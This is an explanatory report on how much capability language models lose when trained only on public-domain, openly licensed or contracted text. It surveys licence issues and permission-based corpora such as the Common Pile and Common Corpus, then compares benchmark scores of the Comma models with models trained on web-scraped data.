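# The capability cost of training AI only on consented or openly licensed data

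## What counts as training with permission, and how is its cost measured?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Developers make one by running an enormous quantity of existing text through it, and most of them copy that text from the web without asking the people who wrote it. They make image, music and video generators in much the same way. Fewer developers use only material they have permission to use: works that copyright no longer protects, works whose owners have released them for anyone to use, and works the developer has licensed by contract. Leaving out everything else may make the finished model worse. The *capability cost* of a data restriction is how much worse it makes the model.

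People who argue about how much capability a model loses by training only on data used with permission often have different restrictions in mind and measure the loss in different ways. Explaining these differences requires a short account of how a model is made.

### How developers make a language model

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The developer assembles a corpus of text, and software splits it into tokens, the units a model reads, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. The *FineWeb Datasheet* gives a count of 69 tokens for a 53-word entry in FineWeb, a web corpus from the AI company Hugging Face.

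The model predicts the next token in a sequence. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more likely next time. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming and some reasoning, because these all improve its predictions. The computation required is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so these two numbers together indicate how much computation a model's training uses.

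A pretrained model can continue a text but is poor at following requests. Post-training improves this with sample answers, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions. Much of the text used at this stage comes from other AI models, and nobody has established whether a person may attach an open licence to the output of a model that learned from unlicensed work. For that reason, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, excluded AI-written text from the corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text on which they pretrained two models, both named Comma.

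Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. MMLU consists of exam questions in academic subjects. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and in HumanEval it writes short computer programs. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers. On a test with four options per question, guessing earns about 25%, so a model that scores 30% is only slightly better than chance.

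### The ladder of data rules

The rules a developer might adopt run from strict to loose. Each one below allows everything the previous one allows, plus something more.

1. Public domain only. Copyright in these works has expired, never applied (as with text by US federal employees), or ended because the owner gave it up.
2. Open licences. The owner keeps the copyright but lets anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose, at most with conditions such as naming the author. This is the test in the Open Definition, which Open Knowledge publishes. The Creative Commons licences CC BY and CC BY-SA pass, as does the MIT licence for software. Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation fail.
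3. Contractual licences. The developer negotiates for access, as OpenAI did with the Associated Press.
4. The open web minus opt-outs. The developer copies everything except sites whose owners have refused, usually through an instruction to crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages. OpenAI, for instance, lets sites turn away its crawler, GPTBot.
5. The whole web. The developer copies whatever a crawler can reach, with no regard to licence or refusal. The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a non-profit that has crawled the web since 2007 and supplied the raw pages for Hugging Face's *FineWeb*.
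6. Pirated copies. The developer also takes books and other works from sites that had no right to distribute them. The Pile, a corpus that the research group EleutherAI assembled in 2020, included roughly 191,000 books from a pirate site, as Quartz's *The pipeline that fed creative work into AI systems* recounts.

The first three rungs make up permission-only training, which excludes the work of authors who do nothing. The rungs from the fourth down include it. Developers often describe their training data as "publicly available", which covers anything a crawler can reach. The phrase is easy to confuse with "public domain", which covers far less.

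Most experiments on permission-only training use the first two rungs. The Common Pile, on which the Comma models were trained, contains no contractually licensed text, so a developer who can pay for licenses could get better results than those models did.

### Why an open licence is weaker than consent

Kandpal and colleagues treat an open licence as permission to train, which is a fair reading of the licences' wording. CC BY lets anyone copy and adapt a work in all media and formats "now known or hereafter devised" ("created" in the current version). That phrase extends the permission to future media and formats, but it doesn't mention future uses. Someone who posted lecture notes under CC BY in 2012 was probably thinking of other teachers. Kandpal and colleagues grant that the owner may never have contemplated AI training. *The Common Pile v0.1*, EleutherAI's announcement of the corpus,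 acknowledges that no widely used licence explicitly mentions AI.

Creative Commons, which writes the CC licences, accepted in its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) that people often treat a CC licence as permission for AI use, and that this follows from the licences' broad terms. It also reported that some creators are comfortable with AI training on their work, some aren't, and many fall in between.

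Some authors never freely chose their licence. Creative Commons, discussing data from African language communities, has noted that research funders often require CC BY or a full waiver of copyright. On GitHub, the code-sharing site, the terms of service place a programmer's comments on a project under that project's licence. An author who regrets the choice can't withdraw the licence from copies already released. The grant in CC BY 4.0, whose text ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, is irrevocable.

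A stricter licence wouldn't necessarily help such an author either. Licence terms bind only where the law requires permission, and many countries have copyright exceptions that allow some AI training without it. Creative Commons' *CC License Guidance* therefore warns that stricter terms may put off human readers without stopping any AI developer. Creative Commons is developing a separate tool, CC Signals, for stating preferences about AI. A trial version is due in early 2027, according to its *cc signals* page.

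Open licences also come with conditions. CC BY-SA requires anyone who shares an adaptation to release it under the same licence. It is unclear whether a trained model counts as an adaptation, but a cautious developer would have to assume it does. Creative Commons advises that following the condition would mean putting a publicly shared model under that licence too. A company that sells access to a closed model might prefer to exclude all CC BY-SA text, including Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. KL3M, another permission-based corpus, excluded CC BY-SA text and ended up with almost nothing except government documents.

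An experiment on openly licensed text measures the capability lost by requiring a licence. Requiring authors to agree specifically to AI training would leave less text and presumably reduce capability further.

### Collection licences and licence laundering

Some corpora have an open licence that doesn't cover the texts in them. FineWeb and Dolma, two large collections of web text, are both released under ODC-By, a licence that permits commercial use and requires only attribution. But Open Data Commons, which publishes ODC-By, restricts it to rights over the database as a whole and "not the contents of the Database individually". It gives the example of a database of images, in which each image keeps whatever copyright it had.

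The crème brûlée text in FineWeb came from a recipe site, allrecipes.co.uk. Hugging Face can license only its own work in selecting and arranging billions of such passages, because it doesn't own the passages themselves. The terms for HPLT (2023), another web corpus, state that its makers own none of the text and license only "the actual packaging". A developer who trains on FineWeb has therefore trained on the open web, the fifth rung, whatever license the download page lists.

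Another problem is licence laundering, in which someone republishes a work under an open licence they had no right to grant, and every copy then carries the false label. For example, a person might upload a television documentary to YouTube and label it CC BY. Automatic checks are poor at catching this. A search for Creative Commons markers on web pages also returns pages where the licence covers only a single photograph and the article around it is fully protected.

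Kandpal and colleagues screened sources by hand for mislabelled licences. They selected more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish original material, checked the 1,000 web domains that contributed the most text, and left out several sources whose licence labels they didn't trust, including YouTube Commons and the scholarly index OpenAlex. They still expect that some mislabelled text got through. Such text is unlicensed, which is a measurement problem as well as an ethical one, because a "permission-only" model that has learned from a lot of it will make the capability cost look smaller than it is.

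### Three ways to measure the cost

The first measure is the difference in score between two models with the same number of parameters and training tokens, one trained on web-scraped text and the other on permitted text. The second is the factor by which the permission-only developer would have to increase training compute to match the web-scraped model's score. The third is the gap between the permission-only model and the best model on the market, whatever that model's training budget.

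These can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose two developers each train 7-billion-parameter models at four budgets and test them on the same benchmark. The best commercial model scores 85.

| Training tokens | Web-scraped model | Permission-only model | Score gap | Permission-only model's distance from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 60 | 57 | 3 | 28 |
| 2 trillion | 63 | 58 | 5 | 27 |
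| 4 trillion | 66 | 59 | 7 | 26 |
| 8 trillion | 69 | 60 | 9 | 25 |

At 1 trillion tokens, the permission-only model scores 3 points below the web-scraped model. To close that gap, its developer has to train on 8 trillion tokens, which takes eight times the compute. The permission-only model is 28 points behind the best model, but the web-scraped model with the same budget is also 25 points behind, so 25 of those points have nothing to do with permission.

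The measures can move in opposite directions. As the permission-only developer spends more, the distance from the best model shrinks from 28 to 25 while the score gap triples. This happens because each doubling of tokens adds 3 points on web text but only 1 point on permitted text. It could happen in practice if the developer runs short of permitted text and has to repeat it, since a model learns less from the fifth pass over a document than from the first.

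If *B* is the budget in trillions of tokens, the web-scraped model scores 60 + 3 log₂*B* and the permission-only model scores 57 + log₂*B*. To match a web-scraped model with budget *B*, the permission-only developer needs 8*B*³ trillion tokens, which is 8*B*² times as many. The compute-equivalent cost is therefore 8 at 1 trillion tokens and 32 at 2 trillion. If both models gained 3 points per doubling of the budget, the gap would stay at 3 points and the compute-equivalent cost at 2. A developer can't determine which case applies from a single pair of models.

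Each measure needs its own kind of evidence. The best evidence for the score gap is a controlled experiment. Kandpal and colleagues, for example, trained otherwise identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora, so differences in score come mostly from the data. This control meant using very small models. The same team also compared the 7-billion-parameter Comma models with models of equal size and token count that other groups released in 2023 and 2024. That comparison matches training budgets but is less controlled, because the older models also used different training recipes, and two years of better recipes may raise Comma's scores relative to theirs.

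Measuring the compute-equivalent cost requires a series of models trained at different budgets on both kinds of text. The two Comma models, trained on 1 and 2 trillion tokens, provide only two of the data points needed. The second is also less reliable. To reach 2 trillion tokens, the researchers trained on the same mixture roughly twice, going through some sources up to 16 times, and they think a mixture designed for that budget would do better.

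The gap between a model trained with permission and the best model can be calculated from published benchmark scores. It's weak evidence about the effect of the data rule, because it also reflects differences in money, compute and post-training. Kandpal and colleagues list scores for Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but caution that it can't be reliably compared with models trained on 1 or 2 trillion. For questions of competition, though, this gap is the measure that matters, because customers choosing between products don't care why one is worse.

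### Two opposed claims

In *written evidence (LLM0113)*, submitted to a UK House of Lords committee in December 2023 and published in January 2024, OpenAI said it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It argued that copyright covers virtually every sort of human expression, including forum posts and scraps of code. It said that training only on public-domain books and drawings over a century old might make "an interesting experiment" but wouldn't meet people's needs.

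Read literally, OpenAI's claim is close to trivial. Openly licensed text and text under contract are both copyrighted, so even the Comma models learned from copyrighted materials. OpenAI was replying to a question about "copyrighted data", which partly explains the wording, but it compared the strictest rung of the ladder with current practice and skipped the two rungs in between, though it mentioned its own licensing deals a paragraph later. Many people took from the reply a stronger claim, that nobody can build a capable model without *unlicensed* work, and this is the one worth testing.

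Stella Biderman of EleutherAI claimed the opposite when announcing the Common Pile in June 2025, writing that "the common idea that unlicensed text drives performance is unjustified". She argued that the Comma models perform about as well as models trained on unlicensed text with the same budget. In the same post, EleutherAI admits that FineWeb still yields better models, and attributes this to the larger pool of text FineWeb draws on, which lets its makers discard more and keep only the best. Developers who ignore licences get a larger pool for the same reason, so Biderman's claim holds only if the supply of permitted text can grow, as EleutherAI expects.

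OpenAI and Biderman could both be right, because OpenAI was talking about the leading models of the day and Biderman about models with equal and fairly small budgets. Biderman's claim holds for large developers too if the score gap stays at a few points as budgets rise. But if the gap widens as in the invented table, models trained on permitted text could score close to those trained on web text at 1 trillion tokens and well below them at 36 trillion.

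## How much text is available with permission, and what does it lack?

Whether models trained only on permitted text fall further behind as budgets grow depends first on how much of that text exists. Several groups have tried to collect it. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) introduced the Open License Corpus in *SILO Language Models*. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) gathered 132 million documents under legally cautious rules in *The KL3M Data Project*. The French company Pleias compiled a multilingual collection, which Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Common Corpus*. Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) combined 41 German sources in *The German Commons*, and van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) did similar work for Dutch in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*.

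| Corpus | Released | Size | Languages | What it admits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open License Corpus | 2023 | 228 billion tokens | Mainly English | Public domain, permissive software licences, CC BY, CC BY-SA |
| Common Corpus | November 2024 | About 2 trillion tokens | Nine languages with at least 10 billion tokens each | Public domain and open licences, including share-alike |
| KL3M | April 2025 | 580 billion tokens ready for training, at least 1.2 trillion in all | English | Public domain and permissive licences, no share-alike |
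| Common Pile | June 2025 | 7.6 TB, or 1.8 TB after filtering | English | Public domain and open licences, including share-alike, where the compilers trust the label |
| German Commons | October 2025 | 155 billion tokens | German | Public domain and open licences, including share-alike, from established providers |
| GPT-NL Public Corpus | April 2026 | 36 billion Dutch tokens, 207 billion English, 48 billion German and Danish, 232 billion of code | Dutch first | Public domain, CC BY, four kinds of software licence, written consent; no share-alike |

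These sizes aren't strictly comparable. The German Commons total is on the high side because Gienapp and colleagues counted tokens with GPT-2's English tokenizer, which tends to break German words into more pieces than a German tokenizer would. At the four bytes per token implied by the Comma training figures, the Common Pile's 7.6 TB would come to nearly 2 trillion tokens, but cleaning leaves about 460 billion. Adding up the rows would also count a lot of text twice, because the German Commons starts from the German part of Common Corpus and GPT-NL takes all its code from Common Corpus.

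Langlais and colleagues put the training totals of DeepSeek v3, Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen3 between 14 and 36 trillion tokens, which is 7 to 18 times the size of Common Corpus. Qwen3's total of 36 trillion is nearly 80 times the size of the filtered Common Pile. Training totals count a passage again each time the model reads it, so these developers may have had less distinct text than these totals.

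The supply is growing. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that 3.8 TB of the Common Pile, about half, dates from 2020 or later, although code makes up nearly two thirds of the unfiltered corpus, so it probably accounts for much of the growth. Governments have started to help. The French Ministry of Culture supported Common Corpus, according to Techdirt's *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global*, and the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs funds GPT-NL. But some sources are getting harder to copy. In July 2024 StackExchange stopped posting its full archives to the Internet Archive, and the export tool that replaced them omits many questions that are still on the site.

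### Why the corpora admit different text

The biggest disagreement is over share-alike licences such as CC BY-SA, which covers Wikipedia. Bommarito and colleagues asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, how a model developer could comply with the licence. The Foundation answered that a general notice to customers wouldn't be enough, because the notice has to reach everyone who receives the content. Tracing an output to the articles behind it is very difficult and may be impossible, so they left Wikipedia out of their corpus to avoid burdening later users. They also argue that a licence works as a contract, which a developer might breach even where copyright law excuses the copying, but courts disagree about that.

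Van Oort and colleagues want companies to be able to build commercial products on their corpus, so they exclude share-alike text in case a trained model counts as an adaptation.

CC BY also requires credit, so it raises the same attribution problem. Min and colleagues left all their Creative Commons attribution text out of their main experiments because it's unclear what crediting an author would mean for a language model. That cut the Open License Corpus from 228 billion tokens to 100 billion, 59% of them code. The public domain alone would have given them 31 billion tokens, 86% of them legal text. Small differences between licences that most readers would call "open" can therefore more than halve a corpus and change which kind of text dominates it.

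Dataset compilers also disagree about which license labels to trust. Langlais and colleagues built their science collection from the papers that OpenAlex lists as public domain, CC BY or CC BY-SA. Kandpal and colleagues distrust those labels, so they took papers from PubMed Central, arXiv and a filtered set of open-access articles instead. They also rejected a set of Hacker News posts that the Open License Corpus had included as MIT-licensed.

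Strict licensing standards are easier to meet in English than in languages with less open text. The Common Pile leaves out YouTube Commons, a collection of video transcripts, but the German Commons takes 14.5 billion tokens from it, almost three quarters of the German collection's web text. Van Oort and colleagues machine-translated English and Spanish transcripts from YouTube Commons into 6.2 billion tokens of Dutch, about a sixth of their Dutch text. Gienapp and colleagues say they accept the license labels of libraries, universities and similar providers without auditing them, partly because open German text is so scarce.

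How much unlicensed text gets in this way is uncertain. Bommarito and colleagues report that even a cursory look at Common Corpus found a significant quantity of copyrighted or restrictively licensed material, but they don't put a number on it. When Gienapp and colleagues applied stricter rules to its German portion, it shrank from 112 billion tokens to 70 billion. Those rules covered quality as well as licensing, so the 42 billion tokens removed are at most an upper bound on the amount of unlicensed text. Even careful compilers can't rule out unlicensed text, because a public-domain government report may quote a book that is still in copyright. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* reports one critic's view that a corpus with fully cleared rights remains a moving target.

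### Finding licensed pages on the open web

Government archives and scientific repositories are easy to find and mostly state their terms, but openly licensed text on ordinary web pages is much harder to identify. Kandpal and colleagues used a text pattern to search 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, about half of those available, for CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0 (a full waiver of copyright) notices. They then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and found only 537 with a licence that covered all of their text. For the rest, the licence either did not cover all of the text or could not be confirmed.

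The 52 snapshots total 260 million pages, but Common Crawl repeatedly revisits the same pages, and the released collection holds 51 million. Further filtering for English, length, quality and toxicity, and removing more duplicates, left 6.9 million pages. These total 58 GB, or about 14.5 billion tokens, equal to 0.04% of the amount Qwen3 trained on.

Van Oort and colleagues started with a more selective search, using software that parses each page and records where the licence notice appears. A notice in the footer counts for more than a link in the middle of an article. Across seven snapshots, the search found 2.8 billion tokens of Dutch, including duplicates. They then dropped every domain with a share-alike or non-commercial licence, kept only text whose licence notice was in a header or footer, and checked the largest remaining domains by hand, since a footer notice may cover only the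 site's icons. About 37 million words remained, between 1% and 2% of the original. Part of the loss came from excluding share-alike text, which removed Wikipedia.

So little survives mainly because few site owners choose an open licence. Many who do display it as an image badge, which a text search can easily miss. Others write terms that no program can interpret, such as "Licensed under MIT-ish terms", an example from Kandpal and colleagues.

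Checking licences by hand removes still more text. A few people can inspect 1,000 domains but not a million, so a developer who insists on certainty has to discard the small sites, including any personal blog whose owner deliberately chose CC BY. Some of the missing text is therefore available with permission but too laborious to verify. Better licence detection could recover it without persuading any more authors to license their work, though nobody knows how much of it there is.

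### What the corpora contain

The Common Pile has the most detailed published breakdown. The table below groups its 30 sources by kind, omitting a few small ones. The last column shows each kind's share of the text that the first Comma model was trained on.

| Kind of text | As collected (GB) | After filtering (GB) | Share of Comma's training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4,775 | 260 | 13% |
| Patents | 1,003 | 661 | 4% |
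| Wikis | 528 | 71 | 10% |
| Scientific papers | 371 | 351 | 34% |
| Creative Commons web pages | 260 | 58 | 9% |
| Old books | 244 | 137 | 2% |
| Other law and government | 169 | 128 | 4% |
| Forums and chat | 165 | 135 | 20% |
| News | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.04% |

Code and patents account for three quarters of the raw collection. Filtering removed most of the code, because Kandpal and colleagues kept only well-documented files with some educational value, in 15 programming and markup languages. Patents then become the largest category by far, at more than a third of what's left, but the Comma model was trained on only a quarter of them. The researchers had trained a separate small model on each of the larger sources to decide how much of each to use, and found that a source's size had little to do with its quality. They gave patents a low weight and repeated many of the better sources up to six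 times. The amount of permitted text that a developer would want is thus a good deal smaller than the headline figures.

Much of the text in Common Corpus is old. When Pleias released it, 927 billion of its 2 trillion tokens came from public-domain books, newspapers and the Wikisource library, according to the breakdown reproduced in *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset* (Willison, 2024). Another 388 billion came from government, financial and legal documents, and only 132 billion from Wikipedia, YouTube, StackExchange and other web sources. Old newspapers and books make up about four fifths of the German Commons.

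This mixture follows from how text becomes free to use. US federal employees' work has no copyright, funders press scientists to publish openly, programmers have long shared code, and copyright on books eventually expires. In the United States, books published before 1929 were in the public domain as of 2024. None of these routes makes a typical recipe blog free to use. Langlais and colleagues compared Common Corpus with the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb and found that fewer than 2% of pages overlapped. As they point out, this is an advantage for developers who want to add Common Corpus to web text, but it also means that developers who can't use web text are missing almost everything on those sites.

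### What is missing, and which abilities should suffer

The most obvious gap is text about everyday life. Kandpal and colleagues note that personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports are poorly represented in the Common Pile. Its dedicated cooking site, Foodista, contributes 0.08 GB. People seldom explain in a patent or a court ruling that a cake should cool before it is iced, so a model trained on such text should be weaker at practical common sense. The Comma models do poorly on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday scenes that depends heavily on the poorly represented topics. Text about science, law and programming should help with exam questions and code.

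Recent news is almost entirely absent. The Common Pile contains 0.4 GB of text from 20 news sites, including Global Voices, Meduza and the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service. Nearly all of the German Commons' 73 billion tokens of news come from historical archives. Wikinews, which volunteers write, contributes about 10 million tokens. A model trained on this material will probably know little about living politicians, current companies or recent events. Century-old newspapers can teach it grammar and narrative, but also outdated facts, scanning errors and the prejudices of the time. Van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that their archival collections contain a lot of harmful content, but kept them because they record Dutch history and culture.

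Contracts can fill this gap. Van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that their public corpus has little recent information about the world. To train the GPT-NL model, the project therefore licensed about 25 billion more Dutch tokens from the national consortium of news publishers and other partners. This increases its Dutch text by more than two thirds, but nobody outside the project can see the licensed text.

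Modern books are scarce too. The Open License Corpus contains 2.9 billion tokens of books, compared with 47.1 billion in the Pile, which included pirated books. A model trained only on permitted text should therefore be weaker at fiction, contemporary dialogue and sustained argument. Langlais and colleagues see the old literature in their corpus as a remedy, since over 30% of requests in a large sample of ChatGPT conversations involved creative writing and web corpora contain little of it. Nineteenth-century novels probably do teach plot and style, but they're a poor guide to how teenagers talk today.

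Most smaller languages have all these gaps at once, and far less text. Common Corpus includes only about 8 billion tokens of Dutch, mostly from material some 140 years old. The GPT-NL Public Corpus raises that to 36 billion, but about 23 billion of those come from councils, ministries, parliament and the courts, including 14 billion from municipal council papers. For Polish, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) offers 3.1 billion words published before 1918. The cutoff is deliberate, since the corpus is meant for historical language models, but its size gives a rough idea of how little text a mid-sized language can get from expired copyright. A model limited to such sources would probably write stiff, official or antiquated prose and miss much of everyday speech. That matters less for GPT-NL, which is meant to explain documents supplied to it, than for a general-purpose chatbot.

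## How do openly licensed models compare with others given the same budget?

The contents of the Common Pile suggest that a model trained on it will do well at exam questions and code but badly at common sense. The scores Kandpal and colleagues report mostly match this prediction, both in their controlled test of small models and in the two larger Comma models, which are closer to what a developer would use.

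### Identical models, different text

For the controlled test, the team trained seven 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. Four of the corpora are meant to contain only public-domain and openly licensed text: KL3M, the Open License Corpus, Common Corpus and the Comma dataset (the Common Pile after filtering and reweighting). The other three, the Pile, OSCAR and FineWeb, include text regardless of its licence. OSCAR is a fairly lightly filtered web corpus, while FineWeb is heavily filtered.

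All seven tests are multiple choice. ARC and OpenBookQA consist of school science questions, and CommonsenseQA covers everyday concepts. PIQA offers two ways of doing a practical task, only one of which would work, and SIQA is about how people react in social situations.

| Training corpus | MMLU | ARC | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | PIQA | CommonsenseQA | SIQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
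| KL3M | 26.3 | 31.8 | 28.4 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 26.8 | 38.0 | 34.2 |
| Open License Corpus | 27.5 | 33.1 | 27.4 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 27.7 | 38.5 | 35.3 |
| Common Corpus | 27.0 | 34.2 | 30.2 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 26.4 | 37.7 | 35.7 |
| Comma dataset | 29.5 | 38.0 | 32.4 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| The Pile | 27.8 | 37.0 | 28.6 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 31.5 | 38.2 | 38.0 |
| OSCAR | 27.6 | 35.4 | 30.4 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 32.1 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
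| FineWeb | 29.1 | 38.0 | 34.2 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 33.6 | 40.3 | 42.4 |
| Guessing | 25 | about 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 20 | 33 | 29 |

The last column is the unweighted mean of the seven scores. Kandpal and colleagues report averages 1.3 to 2.0 points higher, which is the difference an eighth test with scores around 50% would make. That test may be Winogrande, a two-option test that they dropped because Comma's training text includes it.

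The Comma dataset beats the other three openly licensed corpora on every test, though Common Corpus may be at a disadvantage because the tests are in English and much of its text isn't. Comma's average score is slightly above the Pile's, level with OSCAR's and 3.2 points below FineWeb's. About 90% of the gap with FineWeb comes from three tests: HellaSwag (8.3 points), PIQA (7.6) and CommonsenseQA (4.0). Comma and FineWeb tie on ARC, and Comma leads by 0.4 points on MMLU.

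Kandpal and colleagues correctly describe Comma as the best corpus for MMLU and ARC, but the models are too small for MMLU to be a useful comparison of corpora. All seven models score within five points of guessing on it. HellaSwag scores range from 29.9 to 48.2, so the everyday tests largely determine the average. The comparison also puts Comma at some disadvantage, since 13% of its tokens are code and none of the seven tests involves programming.

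Tuning on the benchmarks also affects the comparison. Hugging Face chose FineWeb's filters partly by how small models scored on these same tests, and Kandpal and colleagues used the tests to decide how much of each source to include in Comma. This tuning gives neither corpus an obvious advantage over the other, but it probably gives both an advantage over the Pile and OSCAR, which makes Comma's tie with those two less impressive.

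### Why FineWeb does better

Kandpal and colleagues think FineWeb does better because its makers had more text to select from, and the OSCAR scores give this view some support. OSCAR and FineWeb both come from Common Crawl, but FineWeb scores 3.0 points higher on average, nearly as much as its lead over Comma. This suggests that better selection from the same source can produce a gap of that size.

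Selection doesn't explain the whole gap. OSCAR is only lightly filtered, yet it beats Comma by 3.9 points on PIQA and 2.5 on CommonsenseQA. The more likely reason is subject matter. Even badly filtered web pages include a lot of practical advice, such as how to unblock a drain or pack a suitcase, that patents and scientific papers lack. Comma's deficit to OSCAR is about half its deficit to FineWeb on PIQA, but only about a tenth on HellaSwag. This split between selection and subject matter is rough, because filtering a web corpus also changes its mix of subjects.

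A shortage of text can't explain the gap at this scale, because the filtered Common Pile holds about 460 billion tokens and these models trained on 28 billion. The experiment measures the gap that developers who use only permitted text face before they run short of it.

Adding a small amount of data can narrow the gap. About half a percent of the Comma dataset consists of questions, instructions and similar exercises whose licences were traced by the Data Provenance Initiative, a project that audits training datasets. Kandpal and colleagues retrained the model without this material to check that it wasn't giving Comma an unfair lead. The mean score fell from 39.2 to 38.5, with larger drops on two tests of everyday reasoning, HellaSwag (2.3 points) and PIQA (2.0). If those drops aren't due to chance, about 140 million well-chosen tokens improved everyday reasoning more than billions of tokens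 of patents would have.

A ranking at one model size may not hold at another. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) used one fixed procedure to train models of four sizes, from 0.13 billion to 1.7 billion parameters, on Comma and several other corpora. MixtureVitae, which adds synthetic text to permissively licensed sources, ranked near the bottom at the smallest size but matched an educational selection from FineWeb at the largest.

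### The Comma models against models from 2023 and 2024

The first Comma model, trained on 1 trillion tokens, averages 54.7 on eleven tests. Five models with the same parameter count and training budget, all trained on unlicensed text, average between 48.6 and 54.5. Kandpal and colleagues note that Comma wins on more than half the tests. This is true against the three models in their main comparison (Llama 1, MPT and RPJ-INCITE), but Comma leads on five of the eleven when StableLM and OpenLLaMA are included.

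The second model had twice the budget and was compared with Llama 2 from Meta, DeepSeek LLM from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OLMo Twin from the Allen Institute for AI. Two of the tests, HumanEval and MBPP, contain short programming problems. A problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts works, so scores are higher than they would be with a single attempt. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and ARC has separate hard and easy sets.

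| Test | Comma v0.1-2T | Llama 2 | DeepSeek LLM | OLMo Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, hard set | 45.8 | 48.5 | 49.5 | 45.2 |
| ARC, easy set | 71.8 | 69.5 | 67.7 | 67.5 |
| MMLU | 49.8 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 28.2 |
| BoolQ | 78.6 | 80.2 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| HellaSwag | 64.4 | 76.2 | 74.1 | 73.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 46.2 | 48.4 | 52.0 | 48.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 64.0 | 62.8 | 66.6 | 61.8 |
| PIQA | 72.5 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 77.9 |
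| SIQA | 52.3 | 50.8 | 51.6 | 48.5 |
| HumanEval | 44.2 | 26.1 | 43.1 | 18.2 |
| MBPP | 41.5 | 28.5 | 43.8 | 27.5 |
| Average of all eleven | 57.4 | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.6 |
| Average without the coding tests | 60.6 | 62.1 | 62.2 | 58.0 |

Comma's overall average is 1.6 points higher than Llama 2's, but 1.5 points lower when the two coding tests are excluded. Comma is 18 points ahead on HumanEval and 12 behind on HellaSwag, so the average depends mostly on how many tests of each kind the researchers included. At 1 trillion tokens, excluding the coding tests also drops Comma from first place to fifth out of six. Its average is then 58.9, about a point behind the four models above it.

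Comma's coding lead makes it more useful, but it is weak evidence of how much capability is lost by requiring permission. A developer who ignores licences can use all the openly licensed code that Comma learned from, plus the rest of the web, so requiring permission only removes options. When a permission-only model does better, it's because its developers chose a better data mixture or training method. DeepSeek LLM, which was trained without the restriction, matches Comma on code.

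The HellaSwag deficit is different because a developer who uses only permitted text can't easily get the text that's missing. It's also too large to be explained by variation between training runs. Kandpal and colleagues trained two more versions of the 1-trillion-token model with different settings. Across the three runs, scores ranged from 45.2 to 50.8 on the hard ARC questions and from 69.9 to 74.7 on BoolQ, so a gap of three or four points on a single test may mean nothing. HellaSwag scores stayed between 60.8 and 62.9, while the lowest score among the five rivals was 70.3.

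The two Comma models also allow a crude estimate of how much more compute Comma would need to match Llama 2. Doubling the training tokens raised the average without coding by 1.7 points, and at that rate, catching up would take a little under one more doubling. On HellaSwag, doubling added 1.8 points, so closing the 11.8-point gap would take six or seven doublings, or about 90 times the compute. Two models are far too few to establish a trend, and the second also used different training settings. Still, more compute could plausibly close the gap on the average, but it seems very unlikely to close the one on HellaSwag.

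### Newer methods and repeated text

Some of Comma's advantage over these older models comes from newer training methods. For example, its developers averaged the parameters of ten versions of the model saved near the end of training, a method they took from Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3. Without averaging, the first Comma model scores 53.6 instead of 54.7, which would put it fourth of six, behind OpenLLaMA, MPT and StableLM. The 2023 models presumably did not use averaging, so this one change in method, unrelated to data, is enough to explain Comma's first place.

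Data recipes have improved as well. DeepSeek LLM beats OLMo Twin by 7.2 points with the same budget, and by 20 points on MMLU, though neither developer restricted itself to permitted text. Better recipes also helped later models from the Allen Institute. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its 7-billion-parameter model scores 49.1 on HumanEval, against 16.3 for its predecessor OLMo 2, and 54.7 against 41.7 on a group of mathematics tests. Some of the improvement comes from a larger training budget, and the scores aren't comparable with Comma's because the test procedures differ. Even so, the gains make it unlikely that Llama 2 shows the most a developer can get out of 2 trillion tokens of web text.

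FineWeb is therefore a fairer comparison than Llama 2, and it clearly outperforms Comma. However, the FineWeb comparison was only run up to 1.7 billion parameters and 28 billion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on FineWeb with Comma's methods and budget would settle the matter, but Kandpal and colleagues didn't do this.

Repetition, however, probably put the second Comma model at a disadvantage, since it was trained on some sources 16 times. Based on the source sizes and mixture weights in the paper, the mixture holds only about 315 billion distinct tokens, which the second model was trained on more than six times on average. A mixture planned for 2 trillion tokens could have used more of the patents and government documents and repeated the better sources less.

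One of the extra runs spent the first third of its 1 trillion tokens mostly on patents and old books and saved much of the better text for the end. Its average score was 53.5, against 53.6 for the standard run without parameter averaging. Poor text early in training apparently did little harm, so a developer short of good text may have better options than training on the same text a dozen times.

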